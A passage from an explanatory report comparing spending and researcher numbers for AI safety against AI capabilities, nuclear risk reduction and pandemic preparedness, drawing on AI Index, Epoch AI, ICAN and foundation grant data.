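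A commenter on *IAPS mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, which also collected company papers, called counting papers "crude". Counting ignores the quality of the papers and misses useful work that never becomes a paper.

### Why a share of papers is not a share of money

Bengio and colleagues' estimate of 1% to 3% is a share of publications, so it doesn't show what share of the money safety received. Readers could easily confuse the two, because Bengio and colleagues write just before the estimate that humanity puts vast resources into making AI more powerful and far less into safety. They also later ask companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

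The funding estimate for 2023 doesn't match either count of safety papers. Donors, companies and public science funders spent roughly $120 million on AI safety that year. ETO's data imply at least 12,000 safety articles, which works out to at most $10,000 per article, while a single American graduate scholarship costs $49,000 a year. Universities and other employers must have paid for most of those articles with money that the funding estimates leave out. Divided among the 101 conference papers, the same $120 million comes to $1.2 million each. That is far more than a paper costs, because much of the money paid for policy work, training and research published elsewhere.

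Publication habits can also change the share, even when spending stays the same. Semafor reported that large technology companies had begun publishing less after ChatGPT and keeping their breakthroughs to themselves. If they withhold capabilities research more often than safety research, safety's share of papers rises. This can explain only a little of the increase at the conferences, because the number of safety papers grew tenfold between 2023 and 2026.

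The cost of computing is the biggest reason that safety's share of papers differs from its share of money. If researchers publish 100 papers that cost $100,000 each, and two are on safety, then safety has 2% of both the papers and the money. If one of the other 98 instead describes a model that cost $100 million to develop, safety still has 2% of the papers but less than 0.2% of the money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

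## How much money and how many people went into AI capabilities?

GPT-4 was one model from one company, whereas a total for AI capabilities would have to cover every laboratory, every internal team at companies such as Google and Meta, and publicly funded research. Nobody has reliably added all of that up, so people who compare safety with capabilities usually use a figure collected for another purpose. Four kinds of figure are available, and for 2023 the largest is about a thousand times the smallest.

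| Measure | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corporate investment in AI | $202 billion | $337 billion | $235 billion | $189 billion |
| Private investment in generative AI | | | About $3 billion | $25 billion |
| Spending of one laboratory, DeepMind | About $1.3 billion | | | |
| Development of one leading model | $6–9 million (GPT-3) | | | $140–190 million (GPT-4) |

The first two rows come from the AI Index, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The survey plots generative AI investment for 2020 and 2021 but does not print the values. The DeepMind figure is Hilton's, taken from the company's accounts for 2020 and converted to dollars. The last row is derived from an Epoch AI study that included staff costs for only four models.

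### All corporate investment in AI

The figures in the first row come from Quid, a data company that uses software to search news, company records and patents for deals. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) adds up four kinds of deal: private investment in start-ups, mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes, and public share offerings.

The total investment reported for a given year depends heavily on the edition of the AI Index report. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) put investment in 2020 at $67.9 billion, while the edition published three years later put it at $202.5 billion.

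| Edition | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $67.9 billion | | | |
| 2022 | | $176.5 billion | | |
| 2023 | $146.7 billion | $276.1 billion | $189.6 billion | |
| 2024 | $202.5 billion | $337.4 billion | $235.0 billion | $189.2 billion |

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) explains that Quid keeps adding companies to its database, which raises the investment totals for past years. Figures for 2020 and 2023 are therefore best compared within one edition. Investment nearly tripled between those years according to the first figure published for each, but fell by 7% according to the 2024 edition.

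The figure for the latest year in each edition is probably too low for the same reason. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) gives $252.3 billion for 2024 and reports 26% growth in a headline. If the 26% refers to that total, the figure for 2023 had risen to about $200 billion in that edition.

Much of the money was spent on buying existing businesses. Acquisitions made up about half of the total in 2021 and 2022 and 43% in 2023. The five largest acquisitions Stanford HAI lists for 2022 were Nuance (speech recognition and medical software), Citrix (remote working), Avast (antivirus programs), AspenTech (industrial software) and Vivint (home security). Together they cost $56.9 billion, or 30% of all the AI investment reported for that year in the same edition of its report. The $19.8 billion Microsoft paid for Nuance went to Nuance's shareholders. Some of Nuance's engineers may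 have gone on to improve AI systems, but the price does not measure their research budget.

The year in which an acquisition is counted can also change. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) lists Nuance and Avast among the deals that drove up the figure for 2021, but the next year's report lists both under 2022, probably because the buyers announced the deals in 2021 and completed them in 2022. Together, the two deals are worth $27.8 billion, several hundred times what donors gave to AI safety in 2023.

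Private investment in AI start-ups excludes acquisitions but is still too broad a measure of spending on AI capabilities. It came to $64.0 billion in 2020, $132.4 billion in 2021, $103.4 billion in 2022 and $96.0 billion in 2023, by Stanford HAI's revised count. The largest single investment in 2022 was $2.5 billion for GAC Aion, a Chinese maker of electric cars. In 2020, according to the AI Index, drug discovery received the most investment, $13.8 billion, and education ranked third, partly because of an online education platform in China. These companies use AI, and some of them do research on it, but most of their money goes to cars, clinical trials and lessons.

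The total also omits some of the most important spending on capabilities. It counts investments and acquisitions, such as Microsoft's purchase of Nuance, but not what Google, Meta and Microsoft pay their own AI researchers or spend on their own computers. It also leaves out government research, an omission that matters most for China, where both central and local governments were spending heavily. These omissions don't offset the inclusion of car factories in any predictable way, so I would use this measure only to show that AI was a large industry.

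### Private investment in generative AI

Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, produce text, images or other media. Investment in companies that build them is closer to capabilities research, because several of those companies train the most advanced models themselves. Stanford HAI reports $25.2 billion for 2023, nearly nine times the 2022 amount and about 30 times the 2019 amount, which implies roughly $2.8 billion in 2022 and $0.8 billion in 2019. New Electronics' *Funding for generative AI surges* reports a nearly eightfold increase in 2023, which would make the 2022 figure about $3.2 billion.

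Investment figures measure money raised, which a company may take years to spend. New Electronics lists Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI among the year's largest investments. If the AI Index counted all of it in 2023, that deal made up 40% of the world total, but the figure would measure OpenAI's costs only if the company spent all the money that year. Open Philanthropy's five-year grants present the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since this one deal exceeds everything that donors had given to AI safety.

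Some of the money also went into products. For example, a start-up that offers a customer service chatbot may pay another company for the model and spend its own funds on sales staff. Stanford HAI's narrower category of "AI infrastructure/research/governance", which includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection AI, received $18.3 billion in 2023. But this category can also cover companies that sell tools to other developers (infrastructure) or help banks comply with regulations (governance).

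Google developed its Gemini models with its own money, so its costs don't appear under generative AI either. The measure therefore understates capabilities spending most when the research is done by an established company rather than a start-up. Before 2022 that would have been a large omission, since DeepMind and Google Brain were among the leading groups. The ninefold growth in one year shows how quickly investors' interest rose, but it doesn't mean that nine times as much research took place.

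### Spending by the leading laboratories

A laboratory's spending is a better guide to the money going into AI capabilities than its investors' promises. DeepMind's spending is public because British companies must file accounts. Its expenses in 2020 were about £1 billion, which covered staff, computing and everything else it did in pursuit of general AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

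Some of this spending went to DeepMind's safety team and to scientific problems such as predicting the shapes of proteins, rather than to the kind of capabilities research that worries people concerned about extinction. DeepMind's accounts also would not have shown what the rest of Google spent on AI. In addition, a parent company decides what to charge its subsidiary for shared resources such as computers. If it charges less than the market price, the subsidiary's accounts understate the cost of its research.

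Hilton extrapolated from DeepMind's accounts to a worldwide figure of £10 billion (about $13 billion), which is 6% of the corporate investment that Stanford HAI now reports for 2020. He had little evidence for it, but he was trying to estimate the right quantity, which is the cost of making AI more capable. That includes research inside established companies and excludes the purchase of antivirus firms. I would trust his figure to within a factor of about three, which gives a range of about $4 billion to $40 billion.

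OpenAI and Anthropic are private American companies and did not publish comparable accounts for the period, but their funding rounds give a rough idea of their size. Stanford HAI lists a $580 million investment in Anthropic as the third largest in an American AI company in 2022. If Anthropic had spent that money evenly over two years, it would have spent $290 million a year, less than a quarter of DeepMind's expenses in 2020. That even two-year pace is an assumption, and a company that trains large models is likely to spend more in the second year.

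Fundraising, laboratory costs and chip sales can't be added together, because the same money can appear in all three. Suppose an investor gives a laboratory $100 million, the laboratory pays $60 million of it to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends $40 million of that on chips. The three payments total $200 million, but the laboratory had only $100 million to spend on research.

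### The cost of training the largest models

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated costs from the amount of computing that each model needed. They studied 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. Their preferred method asks how much value the computer chips lose while a company uses them for the final training run:

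cost of chips ≈ value at the start × (hours of use ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The factor of 0.32 reflects how quickly newer chips make old ones less valuable. It means a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year. In an invented example, a company has 10,000 chips worth $15,000 each, including their share of the servers and cables, so the whole cluster is worth $150 million. A run of 100 days takes 2,400 of the year's 8,760 hours, so it costs about $13 million, excluding electricity. The company still has the chips afterwards and can use them to train something else.

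By this method, the final training run cost about $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, 20 times as much. The $800 million is the capital a competitor would need, while the $40 million covers energy and the share of the hardware's cost that one training run used up.

A simpler method multiplies the hours by the price of renting chips from a cloud company. The Lowdown Blog's *US Tech Industry Dominates As Gen AI Investment Octuples To $25.2 Billion* (2024) quotes AI Index figures calculated this way, $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra. Rental prices include the cloud company's profit and the cost of idle chips, and Google trained Gemini on chips it had designed itself. Cottier and colleagues found that the rental method gives costs about twice as high on average. For Gemini Ultra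 the cost is more than six times as high, so it exceeds GPT-4's by the rental method but not by the other.

Besides the final training run, developing a model takes computing for trials on smaller models, failed attempts, and adjusting and testing the finished model. Cottier and colleagues assumed that development as a whole takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run alone. On that basis, they estimated that hardware for the whole development cost $4 million for GPT-3 and $90 million for GPT-4. They also estimated staff pay, including company shares, from lists of contributors and typical salaries. For the four models with pay estimates, hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total cost, staff 29% to 49%, and energy the small remainder.

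Dividing the hardware cost by those percentages gives the totals in the first table, $6 million to $9 million for GPT-3 and $140 million to $190 million for GPT-4. The figure for GPT-4 is probably towards the lower end, because Gemini Ultra had the highest share of staff costs. Altman's remark that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million is consistent with this range, but not with the $40 million for the final run alone.

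Of all the measures, training costs include the least spending unrelated to capabilities, but they also leave out the most, including data centre buildings, the purchase of training data, and research that never led to one of the 41 models. A laboratory with an annual budget of $1 billion may release one large model a year, and that model may account for a fifth of the budget. Training costs should serve as a lower limit for what a leading laboratory spends.

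These estimates are more useful for showing change over time. The cost of the final training run for leading models grew 2.4 times a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The rental method gives almost the same rate, 2.5 times, even though its estimates for individual models differ. At 2.4 times a year, costs rise about 14-fold in three years. A comparison of a 2020 capabilities figure with a 2023 safety figure can therefore be badly wrong even if both figures were accurate at the time.

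### Safety work inside the companies

Every measure so far includes some safety research, because the same companies employ people to do it. Subtracting it barely changes the capabilities total. McAleese's estimate of spending on safety teams at four companies in 2023 is about 0.1% of that year's investment in generative AI. An error of a few percent in the investment figure would change the total far more.

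The more difficult cases are methods that make a model both safer and more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best known. People choose which of two answers from a language model they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. The trained model is less likely to insult the user or explain how to make a weapon. It is also much better at following instructions, which is a large part of why ChatGPT succeeded as a product.

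An accountant could classify such work in several ways. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million in a year, including $2 million on research that only a safety team would do and $8 million on human feedback. Counting the feedback as capabilities research leaves safety with $2 million. Counting it as safety gives $10 million, five times as much, while capabilities spending falls only from $98 million to $90 million. Splitting the $8 million evenly is a compromise, but no evidence supports assigning half of it to safety rather than a quarter.

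Another test is whether the company would have paid for the work even if it did not care about safety. If it needed human feedback to sell its chatbot, the spending is not evidence of how much it was willing to pay for safety. By this test, most company spending on human feedback after ChatGPT counts as capabilities spending. Earlier research may count differently, since the method had no obvious market then and many of the people developing it were worried about advanced AI.

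That test suits a reader who wants to know how neglected safety is. A reader who wants to know how safe the models will be should count all useful work, whatever its motive, as Leech did for universities. But useful work can also increase risk, because a method that makes powerful models easier to sell brings in money to build more powerful ones. Spending on human feedback could therefore reduce one risk and bring another closer, and budget categories don't measure how large either effect is.

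The same problem can arise with a whole company. McAleese counted only Anthropic's safety researchers, and I think he was right, because the company's models compete with OpenAI's and training them is capabilities work, whatever else it makes possible. Someone who accepts Anthropic's claim that its work on advanced models is a way to make AI safer might count its entire budget as safety spending. Its $580 million funding round in 2022 would then exceed the roughly $336 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety from 2017 onwards.

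### Where the 100,000 researchers come from

In a 2022 Twitter thread, Todd wrote that more than 100,000 researchers were working on AI capabilities. McAleese repeated the claim in his count of safety researchers but recorded no calculation behind it. The following March, Aschenbrenner (2023) wrote in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that there were "plausibly 100,000" capabilities researchers, compared with 300 people working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

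The essay's only support for this is that 30,000 people attended the ICML conference. Getting from 30,000 to 100,000 means assuming that for every researcher who attended, more than two did not. That may be true, since no single conference attracts the whole field. But many attendees are students, recruiters or engineers who want to hear about new methods, and some are safety researchers. The essay also doesn't say which year the figure is from. Leading conferences were held online during the pandemic and required no travel, so attendance in those years is a poor guide to the number of researchers.

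Leech's estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI better supports a number of this size. The round figure may come from it, though neither Todd nor Aschenbrenner is known to have used it. However, Leech counted every academic in the subject, including those who apply existing methods to medical scans or crop yields, and left out everyone who works at a company.

The figure of 100,000 people is too low if the definition is wide enough. Researchers published roughly 287,000 AI articles in 2022. If each article had three authors and each author worked on three articles, 287,000 people took part. Employers in the United States alone advertised 300,999 AI jobs in 2020, according to the AI Index. That isn't a count of researchers, because most of those jobs must have involved using AI in a business, and the same job can be advertised more than once.

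McAleese objected to the 100,000 figure for a different reason. He would count only people who advance the state of the art, which would make the number "far lower", though he still thought they almost certainly outnumbered safety researchers. He gave no estimate, but the conferences and the largest models provide a basis for a rough one.

| Who counts as a capabilities researcher | Number |
|---|---|
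| Everyone who publishes on AI | Perhaps 287,000 |
| Academic computer scientists working on AI | 84,000–103,000 |
| People who attended ICML | 30,000 |
| Authors at the three leading conferences in 2023 | Perhaps 16,000 |
| Named contributors to Gemini | 941 |
| Named contributors to GPT-4 | 284 |

The figure of 16,000 is a Fermi estimate. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 6,518 papers in 2023 that were not about safety. I assumed five authors per paper and two papers per author. Three papers per author would give about 11,000. The estimate includes people who worked on fairness or reliability, and many accepted papers make no noticeable difference to what the best systems can do, so McAleese might still consider it too high. But it leaves out company researchers who don't publish.

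The contributor lists come closest to his definition, but they include people who spent only some of their time on a model. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the typical contributor to GPT-4 spent about 20% of a working week on it, so its 284 contributors amount to 57 full-time equivalents. They assumed only about 1% for the 428 people whom Google listed simply as contributors to Gemini. The number of named contributors to a leading model grew more than tenfold in under three years, from 25 for GPT-3 in 2020 to 284 for GPT-4.

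Depending on the definition, there were between several hundred and a few hundred thousand capabilities researchers in 2023. About 10,000 to 20,000 seems reasonable for people who were trying to improve general methods. The figure of 100,000 is defensible as a count of AI researchers of every kind, but Aschenbrenner compared it with a number that covers only people working on one difficult safety problem. A fair comparison would define both groups equally strictly. It would also use the same unit, because the 100,000 are individuals, many of whom also teach, while McAleese's and Hilton's safety counts are in full-time equivalents.

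### Spending on AI infrastructure since then

By 2026 the largest figures in discussions of AI spending were for data centres. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put the four companies' planned capital spending for the year at about $725 billion, up from $410 billion in 2025. This money pays for buildings, chips and power supplies, not research. The companies will also use the chips to answer customers' questions and run ordinary cloud services, and Amazon's share includes warehouses.

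Estimating research spending from such a sum also requires knowing how fast the equipment loses value and how much of its time goes to research. At the rate Cottier and colleagues used, chips that cost $100 billion would lose about $28 billion of their value in the first year. If researchers used them for a quarter of that time, the hardware cost of the research would be about $7 billion.

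## How much was spent on reducing nuclear risk?

In the early 2020s, foundations gave roughly $30 million to $50 million a year for work on reducing nuclear risks, and the US government spent more than $2 billion a year on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and the material used to make them. The nine nuclear-armed states spent about $80 billion a year on their nuclear weapons.

Writers use "nuclear security" for three kinds of work. The first, nuclear security in the strict sense, is keeping highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for a bomb, away from thieves. The second, nonproliferation, is stopping more countries from building weapons. The third is trying to make nuclear war less likely or less destructive, for example through treaties that limit arsenals or hotlines between rival governments. One grant can serve several of these aims, since an inspector who checks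 a country's uranium may discover either a theft or a secret weapons programme.

Of the three kinds of work, preventing or limiting war is closest to AI safety in the narrow sense, because a terrorist bomb would be horrific but would not threaten civilisation. Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors from the charity adviser Founders Pledge, argues that large nuclear wars are disproportionately worse than small ones. The Hiroshima bomb killed 70,000 to 140,000 people. One study that Ruhl cites estimated that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 bombs of about that size would kill 27 million people directly and more than 250 million through starvation, as soot cooled the climate and harvests failed. Other researchers expect much less cooling. A nuclear total as strict as McAleese's for AI would include work on the largest wars and leave out most work on theft,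 but the published totals combine all three kinds.

### Grants from foundations

According to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022), private funding for nuclear issues was about $47 million a year. About $15 million of this came from the MacArthur Foundation. The total is based on a database of grants kept by the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of more than 50 donors, and Candid, a non-profit that collects data on philanthropy. Toma ran the funders' group but was writing in a personal capacity, and she wanted new donors to enter the field.

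Her $47 million describes a typical year. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question from 2022, lists yearly totals from the same database:

| Year | Grants on nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

The average for 2020 and 2021 is $30 million. Foundations can take a long time to report grants, so those two totals may have risen later. A few large multi-year awards could also explain the peak in 2018, as with Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety. $47 million still looks high for the start of the decade. By 2023, donors were probably giving less to all nuclear work than to AI safety in the narrow sense.

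Much of the money went to goals other than preventing war. In *Nuclear Challenges*, an evaluation for the MacArthur Foundation, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) counted 228 grants worth $100.8 million that the foundation's programme made to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020. The programme aimed to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate existing stocks. After Donald Trump's election in 2016 it put more money into protecting treaties and institutions, and it also supported talks between Americans and Russians, which bear more directly on war. Founders Pledge found that donors had severely neglected work on what happens after the first weapon explodes, such as preventing a small nuclear war from becoming a large one.

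### MacArthur's withdrawal

In February 2021 the MacArthur Foundation told its grantees by email that it would stop funding nuclear work, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*. It ended the programme with a final round of $30 million for 2021 to 2023. It made its last nuclear grants in 2022, a year before the programme closed, while recipients still had money to spend.

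Gienapp and colleagues had found that grantees produced useful policy ideas and kept governments talking. But they saw no evidence that nuclear treaties and institutions were becoming stable enough for the programme to reach its longer-term aims, which included an international agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. The foundation gave this as its reason for stopping. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, one of the field's main advocacy groups, objected that people had been working on the problem of weapons-usable material since the 1960s and that five to ten years was too short to expect a breakthrough. Failure to get a worldwide agreement on uranium and plutonium is also weak evidence about whether grants can reduce the risk of war.

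MacArthur's share of the field's funding depends on the totals used. Ruhl divides $15 million by $47 million and gets 32%. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* puts the foundation's grants at around $20 million a year. But MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* reports $100 million for 2015 to 2020, an average of less than $17 million a year. If the database's $33.5 million for 2020 is the right total, $15 million would be 45% of the field and $20 million would be 60%. A third is a reasonable average for the years before the withdrawal, but the share may have been higher by the end of that period.

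Estimates of what remained also differ. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, the summary of Ruhl's guide, gives about $30 million a year, roughly $47 million minus MacArthur's $15 million. Toma expected $42 million, because Longview Philanthropy had announced that it would give around $10 million a year to nuclear work. Her forecast was probably too high, because she made it in June 2022, before FTX went bankrupt, and Ruhl points out that one of the FTX Future Fund's largest grants was partly meant to support nuclear grantmaking.

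The loss of MacArthur's funding affected some groups more than others. Toma's data showed that MacArthur supported several organisations that had few other major funders, but the director of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation told Inside Philanthropy that his organisation was stable and would adjust. The MacArthur Foundation's later *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* found that many core organisations had made progress in finding new money.

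### Public money for nonproliferation

The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, has a separate budget for nonproliferation. Congress provided about $2.2 billion for this work in fiscal year 2020 and about $2.5 billion in fiscal year 2023. The money helps other countries guard their nuclear material and convert reactors that run on highly enriched uranium. It also pays for technology to detect secret nuclear tests, disposal of surplus plutonium, and emergency teams. Most of it addresses theft and proliferation, and much less goes to preventing war between countries that already have nuclear weapons.

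The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, checks that countries do not divert material from civilian reactors to weapons. These safeguards cost roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s. The agency's work against theft costs some tens of millions of euros a year and relies mostly on voluntary contributions. The US government pays part of the agency's costs, so adding up national and international budgets can count some money twice.

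The American programme and the IAEA together spent around $2.5 billion a year. 80,000 Hours guessed that total spending on reducing nuclear risk was between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, which is consistent with this sum plus spending on programmes in other countries. On that estimate, MacArthur's $15 million was at most 1.5% of the total, although it was a third of philanthropic funding.

Toma would reply that private money pays for work that governments won't fund, including criticism of their own policies. It can also influence much larger budgets. After the Cold War, MacArthur's grantees helped create the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. But it is hard to know how much of that programme would have happened anyway. Toma herself notes that few politicians would admit a campaign had changed their vote.

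### Diplomacy and deterrence

Arms-control diplomacy belongs in the broadest funding level because its purpose is to reduce nuclear danger. It adds little to the total, since negotiators and inspectors cost far less than missiles, but its effects can be large. The number of nuclear weapons in the world fell from about 70,000 at the height of the Cold War to fewer than 15,000 by the early 2020s, partly because of treaties.

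Spending on deterrence is much harder to classify. Deterrence means threatening to retaliate against an attacker, and its supporters believe it has prevented war between the great powers since 1945. If they are right, a new missile submarine reduces the risk of war and its cost belongs in the total. Critics answer that the weapons make nuclear war possible, whether through a deliberate attack, a false alarm or a crisis that gets out of control.

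Nobody can use history to settle the argument, because there is no record of the same decades without nuclear weapons. Ruhl notes that experts disagree even on whether a country should promise never to use nuclear weapons first. James Scouras, a former Pentagon scientist who reviewed the guide, thinks the United States and its allies have relied too heavily on deterrence and prepared too little for its failure.

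Deterrence and arms control can also support each other. Rose Gottemoeller led the American negotiators of New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. She told Congress that keeping Russia limited for at least another year would give the United States time to prepare for China's growing arsenal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Farewell to arms control*.

Whether to count spending on deterrence affects the total more than any uncertainty about grants. If 5% of the money spent on nuclear weapons in 2022 reduced the risk of war, counting it would add about $4 billion, more than the American nonproliferation programme and the IAEA spent together. It is most useful to leave deterrence out of the main total and report it separately. This also treats nuclear risk and AI alike, since not all of Anthropic's budget counts as safety spending.

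### Spending on the weapons themselves

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) publishes yearly estimates of nuclear weapons spending by all nine nuclear-armed states. It estimated that they spent $82.9 billion in 2022, or $157,664 a minute, which was about $5,000 a minute more than in 2021 (ICAN, 2023).

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic grants | $33.5 million | $27.2 million | $27–47 million | $30–42 million |
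| US nonproliferation budget | $2.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| IAEA safeguards | About €150 million | About €150 million | About €150 million | About €150 million |
| Nuclear weapons, all nine states | $73 billion | $80 billion | $83 billion | $91 billion |

The ranges for grants in 2022 and 2023 come from the estimates by Toma and Founders Pledge and the last yearly total in the database. None of the last row belongs in the broadest funding level unless deterrence counts as risk reduction. Without that row, the level is probably a few billion dollars a year.

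The campaign's estimate of US spending in 2022, about $44 billion, is lower than the government's own figure, even though a group that wants to ban nuclear weapons might be expected to count generously. Toma cites $63.4 billion a year, based on the Congressional Budget Office's projection of $634 billion in costs over 2021 to 2030. That average is too high for 2022 because it includes part of the bill for missiles and submarines due later in the decade, as well as an allowance for cost overruns.

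The British estimate can also be checked. *New report reveals UK spent $6.8bn on nuclear weapons in 2021* builds its total of £4.9 billion from Ministry of Defence data, including £1.85 billion for new submarines and £0.32 billion of contingency funds. Some of the contingency money, which is set aside in case costs rise, may have gone unspent, but removing all of it would lower the total by only about 7%. The figures for countries such as China and North Korea are much less certain because those governments don't publish their nuclear budgets.

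### Are weapons like AI capabilities?

Spending on nuclear weapons, like spending on AI capabilities, pays for the technology that creates the danger. In both cases, the people building the technology have far more money than those trying to prevent a catastrophe, and they can spend some of it on politics. ICAN found that companies with nuclear weapons contracts spent $113 million on lobbying in the United States and France in 2022, more than twice Toma's figure for all nuclear philanthropy. Some of that lobbying must have been about other products, since these companies also make aircraft and conventional weapons.

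Much of the spending on nuclear weapons maintains or replaces existing ones, and a new submarine may carry no more warheads than the old one. Spending on AI capabilities aims to produce systems that can do things no earlier system could, so its total is a better guide to how fast the danger may be growing. AI companies also sell products that people use every day, and they do not want accidents, whereas governments want nuclear weapons only for their power to threaten or destroy.

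Toma compares $42 million in private grants with $63.4 billion in US government spending, a ratio of about 1 to 1,500. This mixes funding levels, as does comparing AI safety grants with all corporate investment in AI. In 2022, the US government spent about $1 on nonproliferation for every $19 it spent on weapons.

### How many people work on nuclear risk?

If a full-time employee costs $150,000 to $200,000 a year, including an office and other expenses, $47 million in foundation grants would pay for 235 to 313 people, and $30 million would pay for 150 to 200. Both ranges are below the roughly 400 people who worked on AI safety in 2022, but they include only people whom foundations could have paid.

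Krepon's *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* describes a community of academics, activists and policy experts at non-profits. Universities pay many of the academics, and some of the others depend on small donations. The IAEA's safeguards department alone employs several hundred people, and government laboratories and ministries employ many more. Including them would bring the count into the thousands, though most would be working on theft and proliferation.

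### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* describes the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which Founders Pledge, Longview, Carnegie Corporation of New York and PAX sapiens set up in 2025. The consortium's first call drew nearly 500 applications, and it gave 12 projects a total of $5.44 million. That is about a third of what MacArthur used to give to nuclear work in a year, and the members might have spent some of the money in this field anyway.

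Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals at more than $68 million, of which the consortium funded about 8%. This suggests that the field was limited by money rather than ideas, although funders who want to attract other donors have a reason to call many proposals promising. The consortium held a second call in May 2026.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. The campaign estimates that spending on nuclear weapons passed $100 billion in 2024.

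## How much was spent on preventing pandemics?

COVID-19 became a pandemic in 2020, so any total for 2020 to 2023 depends heavily on whether it includes spending on the emergency response. *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2023) reports that in 2020 and 2021, low- and middle-income countries received $37.8 billion in health aid to fight COVID-19 and $1.8 billion to prepare for future pandemics.

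Some of the emergency money had lasting value, since a laboratory that tests for COVID-19 can later test for other diseases. But donors gave the money to respond to an outbreak already under way, so it is counted separately from preparedness funding. The table shows how much the total changes depending on what is included.

| What the total includes | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants | $25–40 million |
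| Aid to poorer countries for preparedness, 2020–2021 | $0.9 billion |
| The same aid plus health aid for COVID-19 | $19.8 billion |
| Preparedness spending by poorer countries, donors and global bodies, without COVID-19 | About $19 billion |
| The same plus rich countries' spending at home, if it is 1–3% of their public health budgets | $60–145 billion |

Even the last row leaves out most of the cost of COVID-19. *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (G20 High Level Independent Panel, 2021) estimates that such a pandemic costs governments 700 times the $15 billion a year in extra international funding that the panel called for, or about $10 trillion.

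### Pandemics that could threaten civilisation

Most preparedness money is meant for outbreaks on the scale of COVID-19 or smaller. WHO and the World Bank's *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness and Response (PPR) architecture* (2022) cites a model in which a virus as dangerous as the COVID-19 virus has a 2.5% to 3.3% chance of jumping from animals to people each year, or roughly an even chance over 25 years.

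People who worry about extinction are more concerned about engineered diseases than natural ones. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, asked Ord why he put the chance of extinction within a century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. He answered that humans have survived about 2,000 centuries of natural disease, whereas somebody who designs a weapon may be trying to kill everyone. The 1 in 30 figure is his own judgement, which no record of past attacks could confirm.

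*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023) describes two ways a disease could bring down a society. A "wildfire" pandemic would spread so fast and kill so many that the workers who supply food, water and power would stop going to work. A "stealth" pandemic would infect most people before anyone noticed, as HIV might have done if it had spread through the air. Clinics that test sick patients for known diseases would probably not detect a stealth pandemic until very late. Other preparations, such as trained laboratory staff and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine, would help against both ordinary and extreme outbreaks.

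The share of preparedness spending that reduces the worst risks could therefore be anywhere from none to all, and small changes in that share matter. Just 5% of the $19 billion in the table would be almost $1 billion a year, many times what Open Philanthropy gives. 80,000 Hours guesses that the world spends under $10 billion a year against worst-case pandemics, which is consistent with almost any share up to half. Even so, its *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* argues that work on the gravest outcomes should get more money.

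### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy probably gave between $25 million and $40 million a year to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness from 2020 to 2023. *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* reports that it had made more than 120 grants worth over $200 million by May 2024. *Science Supporting Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* describes a separate programme that had added 16 research grants worth over $36 million. If Open Philanthropy had awarded all of this between 2020 and 2023, it would have given about $59 million a year, so the true average can't be much higher than that. Spread evenly from 2015, when the main programme was getting started, the total comes to $26 million a year.

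80,000 Hours estimated that donors connected with effective altruism gave about $41 million to biosecurity in 2019, close to its estimate of $40 million for AI safety. The biosecurity figure includes other donors, so it fits the upper part of the range.

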